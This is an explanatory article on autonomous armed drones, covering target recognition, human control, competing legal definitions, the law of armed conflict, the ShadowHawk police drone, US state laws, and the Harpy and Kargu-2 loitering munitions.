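# Armed drones that select their own targets, and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

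## How an armed drone selects a target, and which law applies

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. With most armed drones, a human operator still picks out a target, such as a vehicle or a trench, on a video feed and then fires a missile at it or steers the aircraft into it. On some newer drones, software does part of this work, and on a few it can also choose the target. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Since 2012, a coalition of civil-society groups has campaigned for a treaty to ban such weapons before they become common. Governments have argued at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade over how much control people must keep.

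A large reusable drone fires missiles or drops bombs, then flies home. A loitering munition waits over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is smaller and cheaper, and its operator flies it, often straight into the target, by watching the feed from its camera.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition against a tank some way behind the front. The drone navigates to the area where the crew expects the tank, then circles and searches the ground with its camera. In the recognition stage, an operator or software classifies a shape in the picture as a tank. Selection is the decision to attack this particular tank rather than the one beside it or none at all. The drone then dives toward the tank, correcting its course as the tank moves, and the warhead detonates.

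Engineers can automate each of these steps without automating the others. An autopilot that follows a route on a map automates only navigation. A contact fuse automates detonation, and artillery shells have carried one for well over a century. Terminal guidance automates the approach. The operator marks a tank on the screen and software steers the last part of the dive, which is why Ukrainian manufacturers sell it as an answer to radio jamming. A person has still selected the target, even if the radio link fails a second later. An operator can also fly a drone by hand for twenty minutes and then switch on a mode in which software picks the target. An observer can therefore infer little about whether a person or software selected the target from how much of the flight a person controlled.

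Military planners' version of the sequence is "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use it to argue for describing a weapon's autonomous functions one by one instead of calling the whole machine autonomous. They consider software that follows a target a person has identified much less troubling than software that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person, although each automates only one stage.

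A drone sold as having "last mile autonomy" may complete a human's choice of target or make its own. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the phrase as covering both weapons that make the final selection themselves within limits people set beforehand and weapons that fall back on software only when the operator loses contact. The paper reserves "full mission autonomy" for systems that receive a broad goal and work out the plan of attack themselves. Much of the development of these systems concerns jet-sized aircraft, such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, meant to accompany crewed fighters.

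### Automatic target recognition

A drone that selects its own targets needs a way to tell them from everything else on the ground. It uses a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the shape, heat pattern, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and applies force when sensor data match that description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, calls the description a "target profile" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A weapon can use a target profile without artificial intelligence. A landmine's profile is enough weight on a plate, so the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

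Drones that identify targets by camera usually use machine learning. Developers gather images that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "no vehicle" and adjust a statistical model until its answers agree with the labels. Given a new image, the model outputs a category and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.87". The score reflects how strongly the model matches the image to the training examples for that category. It is not a reliable probability that a tank is present, and a model can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training set.

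The software treats an object as a target if its score is above a threshold, and ignores it otherwise. Whoever sets the threshold chooses how to balance two kinds of error, because lowering it makes the software miss fewer tanks but mistake more tractors for tanks.

Accuracy figures for such software mean little without information about what else is on the ground. A hypothetical model flags 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. Over a battlefield with 50 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it flags about 45 tanks and probably one civilian vehicle or none. Over a town with 2 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same model at the same threshold flags about 2 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so about 85 per cent of its "targets" are civilian. This is one practical argument for limits on where such a weapon may operate.

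There is little published detail about real systems. Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean firm, makes an anti-tank missile called Cheongeom whose recognition software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, or less than four hours at 60, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside the vehicle. The conversion is rough, because well-chosen still pictures contain far more variety than continuous footage. Their underlying worry is brittleness, which means that a model tends to fail in conditions its training images did not cover, and a large number of frames does not rule this out. Smoke, snow or camouflage netting may be enough to cause a failure. An enemy will also try to cause failures with decoys and false signals, and the ICRC concludes that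 these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime conditions.

Better training would still leave a harder problem, because a person's legal status often depends on facts that no image contains. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lowers a rifle to surrender and another who is about to raise one and fire. In sensor data, the two movements can look alike. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. A wounded soldier may lie still or wave incoherently from pain, and attacking them is illegal in either case. A civilian's protection can also depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while someone who steals them to help the enemy side loses that protection for as long as the act lasts, though a camera would record the same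 theft in both cases.

Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers also misjudge such scenes, and do so under more pressure. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, quotes Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that machines do not get hungry or afraid and do not forget orders. These traits are an advantage when the task is to apply a clear rule consistently. They do not help when the data lacks the relevant fact, as in most of the ICRC's examples. Software seems to compare better with soldiers when the target is a tank or a warship, which remains a military object whoever is near it.

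### People in, on and out of the loop

Human control over a weapon is often described in terms of a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as with an FPV drone under manual control. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches the display. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after launch, as with a loitering munition that finds and attacks targets without a radio link.

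Weapons that a person supervises ("on the loop") are hard to distinguish from weapons that operate without supervision ("out of the loop"). *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set zone but that its commander can switch off. It classes the gun as out of the loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, because a person's capacity to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. The ICRC, by contrast, lists close-in guns of the Phalanx type among weapons that people supervise and can interrupt. Both descriptions are fair, because the off switch exists but whether anyone could use it in time depends on how many seconds they have and what the display shows.

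Human approval does not guarantee much by itself either. Militaries now use software that recommends targets to an officer, who accepts or rejects them, so a human is formally in the loop. Wood and colleagues argue that such software may lead people to leave the judgement to the machine while still giving the approval, because people tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias) and because a recommendation frames the choice.

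*Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for on-the-loop weapons, which select and attack targets under human supervision. US policy classes these weapons as autonomous and uses "semi-autonomous" for something else, as the definitions below show.

### Competing definitions

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Engaging a target means applying force to it. The ICRC uses almost the same definition and adds that, after activation, something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike, so the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Its definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined, and software that only advises.

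Britain once used a much narrower definition. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition lets a government renounce something that nobody has, and Britain has since softened it. Lundgren and Wood also find the American wording too broad because, read literally, it covers landmines, decades-old missiles that home in on radar, assault dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks people online and posts messages at them. They propose a broad base definition to which lawyers or engineers would add terms for the system at hand, such as its level of autonomy and which of its functions are autonomous.

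The newest wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that has discussed these weapons since 2017. Lundgren and Wood report that in September 2026 it agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life as the result, without a human operator intervening. An earlier draft said only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of that week's talks. The chair restored "identify" in the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, added a subparagraph to address the fear that the word would narrow the category. If a weapon must perform all three functions to count, a government can argue that its drone falls outside the category because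 a person identified the target.

The term "loss of life" excludes little. Lundgren and Wood observe that a weapon built to destroy equipment can also kill, if only through falling debris.

A hypothetical drone shows how much the wording matters. Its operator sees four armoured vehicles driving in a column and marks the column as a whole. The radio link then fails, the software picks one of the four vehicles, and the drone dives at it. The drone cannot attack unless the operator has first marked a group.

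The drone is plainly not autonomous under the British doctrine of 2017. It also fits the US directive's separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The UN text contains a similar exception. Before the group adopted the text, the chair stated, according to a United Nations machine transcript of the session, that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system determines what to attack does not qualify. The column is a formation, so this drone falls outside the text's characterisation of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's text is harder to apply. The operator defined the group, its place and roughly the time, which resembles locking on. But the operator did not choose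 the vehicle that the drone destroyed, and the ICRC is concerned specifically about users who do not choose the specific object.

A software update could let the operator draw a box on a map and order an attack on any armoured vehicle inside it. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon under three of the four definitions, even though its airframe, camera and warhead had not changed.

| Definition | Operator marks one vehicle, software completes the dive | Operator marks a column, software picks a vehicle | Operator marks an area and a category, software searches and picks |
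|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctrine, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| US directive, 2023 | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| ICRC, 2026 | Outside | Arguable | Inside |

The chair also stressed that the UN characterisation depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, the updated drone fits the characterisation even on a day when its operator only marks columns. The two versions look identical from outside, so an inspector would have to examine a drone's software to tell whether it fits.

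### The rules of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds every party to a war. Its rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and most are also part of customary law, which binds even states that never joined the Protocol. None of these rules mentions autonomous weapons, but governments agree that they apply to such weapons. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) report that governments disagree over how the rules apply and whether new ones are needed. Earlier research at the institute traced many of these disagreements to long-standing disputes about the law itself, which autonomy intensifies.

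One dispute concerns when an attack begins. A gunner who fires at a visible tank judges a single target, but a commander who activates an autonomous drone has to judge before knowing what it will strike. The ICRC holds that the attack starts at activation, so the commander must be satisfied at that point that every strike the drone might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Others place the start later or treat a series of strikes as a single attack. The weapon's design supports the ICRC's position, because after activation there is no further human judgement for the law to govern.

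Under the rule of **distinction**, an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Utility trucks are lawful targets while soldiers are using them to reach the front. A commander breaks the rule by sending a drone to hit any truck of that model in an area where families are fleeing in the same model. The ICRC infers from cases like this that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and that states should prohibit those designed or used to attack people. It adds that a swarm of anti-personnel drones unable to recognise surrender could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

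The same principle rules out weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. The ICRC includes among these any system whose effects its user cannot understand, predict and explain, particularly one that keeps learning after activation. Lundgren and Wood largely agree about systems that learn in the field, since these could hardly pass legally required testing. They object only to definitions under which every autonomous weapon learns, because the conclusion that all such weapons are illegal then follows from the definition alone.

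**Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a radar alone in a field easily meets this test, but the attacker may have to spare the same radar if it stands beside an occupied apartment block. Recognition software would label it "radar" in both places, with much the same score. The military advantage also varies, because destroying a radar is worth more just before an air raid than after the enemy has withdrawn its missiles. When several loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that a commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Unrelated strikes need separate justification.

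The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a bus stops beside a targeted tank while the drone is on its way, the operator can call off the attack only if the link to the drone works. The ICRC therefore argues that a commander who could feasibly have used a weapon that allows intervention may have a duty to prefer it, and that a built-in self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the rule. What is feasible depends partly on military circumstances, so an attacker facing heavy jamming may reply that no weapon with a dependable link was available.

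**Review of new weapons.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An army that has reviewed a drone for attacks on tanks must review it again if an update adds trucks to its target categories, because the update changes what the weapon selects. Each state conducts its own reviews, and no outside body checks them. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, which do not include the United States or Turkey. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the Turkish delegation accepted the expert group's paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would follow its own existing obligations.

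All of these rules apply only in armed conflict. When police use force in peacetime, human rights law and domestic law apply instead, and they permit intentional killing only where it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The expert group's text does not cover peacetime policing. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped the reference to international law as a whole and kept only humanitarian law.

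## ShadowHawk: an armed helicopter drone offered to American police

Vanguard Defense Industries, a small company in Conroe, Texas, designed its ShadowHawk helicopter drone for police forces as well as armies. Its chief executive, Michael Buscher, a former US Army special operations officer, told Athlon Outdoors, a publisher of firearms magazines, that development began in mid-2008. The company first spent nearly six months asking soldiers and police officers what they wanted, and the resulting requirements included weapons.

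### The aircraft and its advertised weapons

ShadowHawk is about 7 feet (2.1 metres) long and fits in the back of a large car. Most descriptions put its weight at 49 or 50 pounds (about 22 kilograms) and its top speed at 70 miles per hour. The turbine version can fly for about an hour and the piston version for roughly three. A camera and an infrared sensor send pictures to the ground.

Vanguard advertised the aircraft with a 12-gauge shotgun, a launcher for 37 mm or 40 mm rounds, and the XREP, a wireless Taser projectile. It also offered police a "stun baton", which *New Texas Police Drone Could Carry Weapons* (2011), a Houston television report, describes as a gun that fires bean bags. The lethality of the shotgun and the launcher depends largely on the ammunition. The launcher could fire explosive grenades for an army and tear gas for a police force. In *IACP 2010*, Police1's report from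 that year's police chiefs' conference, Buscher recommended the launcher to search-and-rescue teams for flares and smoke markers.

The company sold four versions. The MK-II had cameras and a full autopilot but no listed weapon. The MK-III added a launcher or shotgun and was for sale only to armies and police. The MK-IV was for sale only to armies.

Vanguard also marketed ShadowHawk as a defence against pirates. According to Athlon Outdoors, a large corporation flew several on surveillance from security vessels off East Africa, to spot suspicious boats up to 17 miles from the protected ship. The article calls the mission classified and does not name the corporation, so the claim rests on Vanguard's word. In March 2013, *Vanguard Defense Industries Shadowhawk UAS Selected For Naval Demonstration* (Rees, 2013) reported that the US Navy had picked the drone for its Stiletto programme, in which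 developers show equipment to naval staff at sea. The programme was open to companies, universities and other agencies, and selection did not mean the Navy had ordered the drone.

### What Montgomery County bought

Vanguard's first local police customer was the sheriff of Montgomery County, north of Houston. A grant from the US Department of Homeland Security paid for the helicopter, which deputies unveiled on a conference table in late October 2011. It had a sheriff's logo and flashing blue lights on its side.

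Reports of the price range from about $220,000 to about $500,000. MuckRock's *Montgomery County, TX drone too heavy to fly under FAA rules* cites the sheriff's documents for a figure of more than $220,000. The television report gives $300,000, and Flake (2012), in *MCSO waiting for right moment to deploy drone*, gives around $500,000. The lower figures probably cover only the aircraft, while the highest covers the whole package. Roden (2014) also puts the cost close to $500,000 and reports that the county's insurance covered about $238,000 of "hard costs" such as optics and avionics, but not training or warranties. Police1 wrote that the grant would also pay for training, insurance and two years of maintenance.

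There is no evidence that the helicopter ever carried a weapon in service. Sheriff Tommy Gage said when it was delivered that he had no immediate plans to arm it, and AVweb's *Sheriff’s Built-To-Be-Armed UAV* states that the county's version had neither a Taser nor a bean-bag gun. Buscher told Courthouse News Service that the police version was not a "weaponized" system and that a launcher for tear gas, smoke and flash-bangs was still in development. Chief Deputy Randy McDaniel was more interested in arming it. He told Courthouse News Service that the office would look into the launcher once it worked, and he said in Athlon Outdoors' *Vanguard ShadowHawk* that the office envisioned a 12-gauge system with "lethal and less-lethal deliveries". He was considering rubber bullets and tear gas in May 2012, according to Hot Air's *Texas sheriff* (2012).

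The helicopter rarely flew. Kirk (2014), in *Sheriff’s office drone crash still under investigation*, reports about 25 hours of flight in two and a half years, mostly for training, and one operational use, to document a crime scene. A certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, allowed only daytime training flights below 400 feet, inside a small circle in the far northwest of the county. The sheriff's papers listed its weight as 29 pounds, still over the FAA's 25-pound limit for police drones. AVweb put the running cost at about $40 an hour, against $500 for a crewed helicopter. Spread over 25 hours, however, the purchase price alone comes to about $9,000 an hour using the lowest reported price and $20,000 using the highest.

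Reports describe three accidents. In autumn 2011 a ShadowHawk hovering about 15 feet up began to oscillate, clipped a SWAT vehicle with its blades and fell. MuckRock attributes this crash to the sheriff's own helicopter, but Buscher told Flake that the aircraft was a military prototype, which Vanguard then abandoned. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 309226* lists an accident to the sheriff's ShadowHawk at the Lake Conroe dam on 22 August 2012 but gives no details. Users write the site's entries, though the site rates this one as verified against investigators' data.

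On 25 April 2014 the helicopter malfunctioned during a SWAT exercise and sank in Lake Conroe. It was carrying a camera and an infrared scanner. Police divers recovered pieces of it on 8 May, and federal investigators were still looking for the cause when Kirk wrote. Buscher told Kirk, "We have never had an incident with this aircraft", which seems to contradict the 2012 entry.

The sheriff's office later turned to smaller camera drones. According to DroneLife's *Texas county to initiate DFR program in Houston suburb*, the office built a fleet of 16, mostly from the Chinese maker DJI, and planned to send one to emergency calls with a certified pilot in control throughout the flight.

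### What "fully autonomous" meant

Police1 described ShadowHawk as "fully-autonomous, fangs-out" air support, and Mortimer (2011), in *Montgomery Country Sheriffs receive Shadowhawk rotary sUAS*, also called it fully autonomous. In the accounts that explain the phrase, it refers to flight, not to attacking without an operator. The helicopter took off and landed automatically, could visit up to 99 map positions that an operator had entered in advance, and could fly back to base if it lost its radio link. Buscher's example ends with the helicopter reaching an address and hovering there "to await further commands".

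Vanguard had therefore automated the navigation step of an attack. In Montgomery County, deputies controlled the flight from a laptop and aimed the camera with a console like a game controller, so whoever was watching the screen had to recognise a suspect. None of the published descriptions mentions software that classifies people or vehicles or chooses what to fire at. The one ambiguous detail is a patented "targeting- and firing-system" for the Taser, which Police1 mentions without explaining. It most likely helped an operator aim.

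A US Army project from the same period used "autonomous" in the same way. *UAV Helicopter Brings Finesse to Airstrikes* (Hambling, 2009) describes the Autonomous Rotorcraft Sniper System, a helicopter drone with a .338-calibre rifle. An autopilot flew the helicopter while a person aimed the rifle on a remote monitor with an adapted Xbox controller. Neither aircraft was an autonomous weapon under the US directive or the UN expert group's text.

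### Lockheed Martin's Shadow Hawk

Lockheed Martin gave almost the same name to an unrelated weapon, an 11-pound glide bomb 27 inches long. Lockheed Martin (2012) announced the bomb's first release from a Shadow 200, a military reconnaissance drone also known as the RQ-7, and FlightGlobal dates the test to 28 March 2012. The drone released the bomb at 5,100 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and it landed eight inches from the centre of a laser spot projected onto the target from the ground. The bomb steered itself to the laser spot, but people had chosen the target. Lockheed Martin offered it to battlefield commanders as an anti-personnel weapon.

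### Why police use is a separate problem

If Montgomery County had armed its helicopter, the rules of war would not have governed its use. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away, because belonging to the enemy's forces normally makes someone a lawful target. Under the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on police use of force, officers may fire only because of what a person is doing or threatens to do, chiefly when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only as a last resort.

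This makes automatic target recognition much less useful, because it identifies types of objects, while whether someone is an imminent threat depends on what they are doing. A man holding a kitchen knife may be threatening someone, surrendering or cooking, and that can change within a second.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that autonomous weapons could not meet these standards. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign for a treaty. The report starts with necessity. An officer judges whether force is needed from tone of voice, facial expression and context, which the report predicts software would miss or misread. It adds that people might not know how to behave in front of an armed machine. The software could mistake their fear of the machine for a threat.

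Any force must also be proportionate to the threat. Police officers judge this by weighing factors like a suspect's mental state and demands. According to the report, programming or training data is unlikely to prepare a machine to do so in situations nobody foresaw. Even where force is justified, officers should try to avoid killing, often by talking. The report says an autonomous weapon is unlikely to be able to defuse a standoff as a person could.

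Protests are especially difficult because marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, peaceful and violent people may stand side by side, and someone acting in self-defence can look like an attacker. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2020 that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". In an earlier, less strict comment on the right to life, the committee opposed developing or using such weapons unless it was first shown that their use would respect that right.

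### Replies to the argument

Much of this case is a forecast about software, and Human Rights Watch hedges it with phrases such as "at least at this point". Later progress has weakened the doubt about negotiation most, because AI systems can now hold a fluent spoken conversation, though talking an armed man into surrender is much harder. Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine violates human dignity when it kills, however accurate it is, because it cannot understand the value of the life it takes. This argument does not depend on technical limits, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who cares mainly about how many people the police kill wrongly.

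Human officers also kill people wrongly, sometimes out of fear. The report concedes that a machine would not act out of fear or anger, and that police officers sometimes violate rights egregiously. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, replies in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that replacing people with machines would be worse, because people can uphold human rights and machines cannot. Her reply doesn't address how often each would shoot the wrong person, which a defender of the machines would want to know.

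Police officers make a more practical case for machines. When North Dakota's legislature considered limits on police drones and robots in 2025, Jason Freedman, the police chief of Grand Forks, wrote that keeping officers at a distance makes them safer and lowers the risk of needless escalation. Casey Yunck, a county sergeant, wrote that a department can replace a damaged machine but not a dead officer. Both letters are in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). The two men were defending machines that people operate, mostly for observing and communicating, so their arguments have little bearing on autonomous weapons. Their point about distance also weakens the case for arming a drone, because an operator in a van two streets away is in no danger. An officer facing a gunman may fire in self-defence, but the operator could justify firing only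 to protect someone else.

The same tests apply to that operator, although Human Rights Watch's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes drones that a person aims and fires. Buscher suggested flying ShadowHawk at 600 feet so that nobody would see or hear it, but a suspect who does not know the police are overhead cannot surrender to them.

### US rules on armed drones

US courts judge police use of force mainly by whether it was reasonable under the Constitution, a looser test than the UN's last-resort standard. Soon after the sheriff's purchase, Courthouse News Service asked Adam Gershowitz, a professor of criminal procedure at the University of Houston, about arming ShadowHawk with non-lethal munitions. He could think of no Supreme Court precedent or constitutional rule against it, and advised the county to adopt specific guidelines.

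Congress has since restricted armed drones through Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. The section, quoted in PetaPixel's *Do NOT Weaponize Your Drone, FAA Warns* (2019), forbids anyone to operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorises it. A dangerous weapon is broadly one used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury, so a shotgun qualifies but pepper spray may not. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gives a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per violation. In 2024 Congress raised the limit for unsafe or unauthorised drone operations to $75,000, according to the FAA. Section 363 sets no conditions for when police may use force from a drone that the FAA has authorised.

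In 2017, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin had bans on weaponised drones, and Maine and Virginia barred police from using them, according to DroneLife (2017). Ohio's House Bill 251, signed in July 2026, bars police drones that carry lethal weapons, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026).

North Dakota came to allow some armed police drones almost by accident. Its 2015 bill was meant to make police get a warrant before searching for evidence with a drone, and the original draft also banned all weapons on drones. According to Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015), an amendment narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, which left police free to use rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1231* (2019) would have extended the ban to less-lethal and non-lethal weapons,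 but its wording is not in the state code today.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly addressed autonomy directly in *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), which passed the House 91 to 0 and the Senate 46 to 0. Counsel Stack's *North Dakota § 29-29.4-05* (2026) shows the amended section in the current code. The section still bans lethal weapons aboard drones. Police may use a less-than-lethal weapon from a drone only if a person controls the weapon remotely and it "cannot be activated autonomously". The bill defines remote control as direct control "by human action and decisions". Before authorising any force, a department must also adopt a policy that covers who may approve it.

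Under this law, a deputy could let ShadowHawk's autopilot fly to an address and then fire a bean-bag round by remote control, provided the round counted as less than lethal. Firing buckshot or letting software fire the bean bags would be illegal. The rule covers what the weapon can do, so a department could not comply just by promising to leave an automatic firing mode switched off.

The law is more permissive about ground robots. Police may use one to deploy a lethal weapon under remote control against a dangerous object such as a bomb, or to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. A draft before the House committee would have let drones use deadly force under similar conditions and required a report to the attorney general within 24 hours. The committee instead extended the existing chapter on drones, which bans lethal weapons, to cover robots. The final bill added the exception only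 for robots.

H.R. 3598, a bill that was before a US House committee in April 2026, would set up an FAA pilot programme for police drones in high-risk situations. The National Police Association (2026), which supports the bill, says the drones would carry only "nonlethal devices like cameras and sensors" and that wording in the 2018 act is now an obstacle. But police departments already fly camera drones routinely, so if the obstacle is Section 363, an exemption would matter mainly for devices that can hurt people.

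The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants lawmakers to act before police start buying armed drones. Writing for the group in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argues that companies' own ethical commitments currently restrain police more than any law does. This understates the effect of Section 363, but companies can change their policies quickly. Guariglia's example is Skydio, a large supplier of drones to American police. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in June 2026 that earlier company statements had led people to believe Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones, and that writing such bans from an office in Silicon Valley was "ultimately misguided". Bry was answering a question about soldiers and did not propose arming police. Guariglia wants cities to refuse to buy weaponised drones and to bar police from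 using multi-purpose drones to cause harm.

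## Harpy and Kargu-2: attack without an operator before the war in Ukraine

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy, a drone that can choose its own targets, in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. It entered service in the 1990s, and several armies have owned it. A crew launches it from the ground, and it flies to a search area, circles there with its receiver on, and dives onto any radar of the right kind that starts transmitting. It can stay over the area for up to nine hours, according to a 2021 article from The Verge reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook.

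A radar gives away its position whenever it transmits, so a crew that expects an attack switches it off. A conventional anti-radar missile stays in the air for only minutes and may lose its target once the radar is off. Harpy can circle until the crew switches the radar on again. If the crew leaves it off, the attacker still benefits because the radar is out of use.

### Why a radar is an easier target than a person

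Harpy's launch crew sets the search area, the route to it and the radar signals that count as hostile in advance. The crew does not know which radar Harpy will find, or when, and no operator approves the dive. Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US directive, the UN expert group's text and the ICRC's definition. IAI called it "an autonomous weapon for all weather" on its website.

Radar signals are much easier to sort than pictures of people. Each type of radar transmits in a known frequency band, with pulses of a characteristic length and spacing, and engineers can store those values in a list. Few other things in a battle area emit similar signals, whereas a camera over a town may pass over thousands of people. A signal from an air-defence radar is also good evidence that the radar is in military use at that moment. A picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he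 is a soldier or a farmer guarding his land.

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told The Verge that a child in the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that image software might mistake the child for a soldier.

Radar targeting can still go wrong. Airports, ships and the attacker's own forces also use radar, so a carelessly chosen area or list of signals could send Harpy to the wrong radar. An enemy can also set up a decoy transmitter. Harpy's receiver cannot detect who is near the radar, so the launch crew has to judge the risk to civilians beforehand.

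IAI's later Harop adds an operator, who watches video from the drone's camera over a two-way data link, picks the target and can call off the dive. The operator can also attack targets that emit no radar signals, such as a truck or a missile launcher. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, nevertheless calls Harop fully autonomous and describes it searching an area for radars and choosing among them. The accounts differ partly because crews can use Harop in either way, letting it home in on radar or choosing the target themselves.

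### What Harpy means for a preventive ban

Harpy had existed for more than a decade when the campaign for a preventive ban began in 2012, so a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself was already too late to be preventive. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, told The Verge that some people call loitering munitions autonomous weapons and others refuse to, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades. Campaigners have to either justify excluding Harpy from a ban or ask armies to give up a weapon they have owned for years.

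Supporters of new rules can answer by asking for a narrower prohibition. In an August 2021 statement to the UN expert group, which Rešlová also reprints, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects and regulating the rest. Harpy would be regulated because it targets equipment, even though a strike would probably kill the radar's crew. The ICRC presented its proposals as consistent with how armies already used autonomous weapons, which was mostly against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. On this view, the ban would prevent the spread of weapons that select people as targets.

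This addresses Harpy's targets better than its lack of supervision. The ICRC also wanted to limit how long and over how large an area a weapon may search, and to ensure that people could intervene and deactivate it in time. A drone that circles for nine hours without an operator would have difficulty meeting those conditions. A government that accepted them might have to shorten Harpy's flights or add an operator link like Harop's.

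Many accounts claim that an army in Libya used a drone that picks out people by itself, the Turkish Kargu-2, in 2020. If they are right, the narrower ban would also be late.

### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

Kargu-2 is a quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. One soldier can carry it, and an operator can fly it by hand or let it steer itself using machine vision. According to STM (2026), the Kargu series entered Turkish service in 2018, has a range of 10 kilometres and can carry an anti-personnel or armour-piercing warhead.

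In early 2020 the Government of National Accord, which the UN recognised and Turkey armed, was defending Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It went on the offensive in late March and had driven them away from the capital by early June. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), independent investigators who monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council, described this campaign in report S/2021/229, dated 8 March 2021.

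The claim about Kargu-2 rests mainly on two sentences in paragraph 63. In the first, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating Haftar forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" lethal autonomous weapons systems, such as Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions". In the second, it described the autonomous systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". In the next paragraph, the Panel added that the two kinds of aircraft subjected retreating units to "continual harassment".

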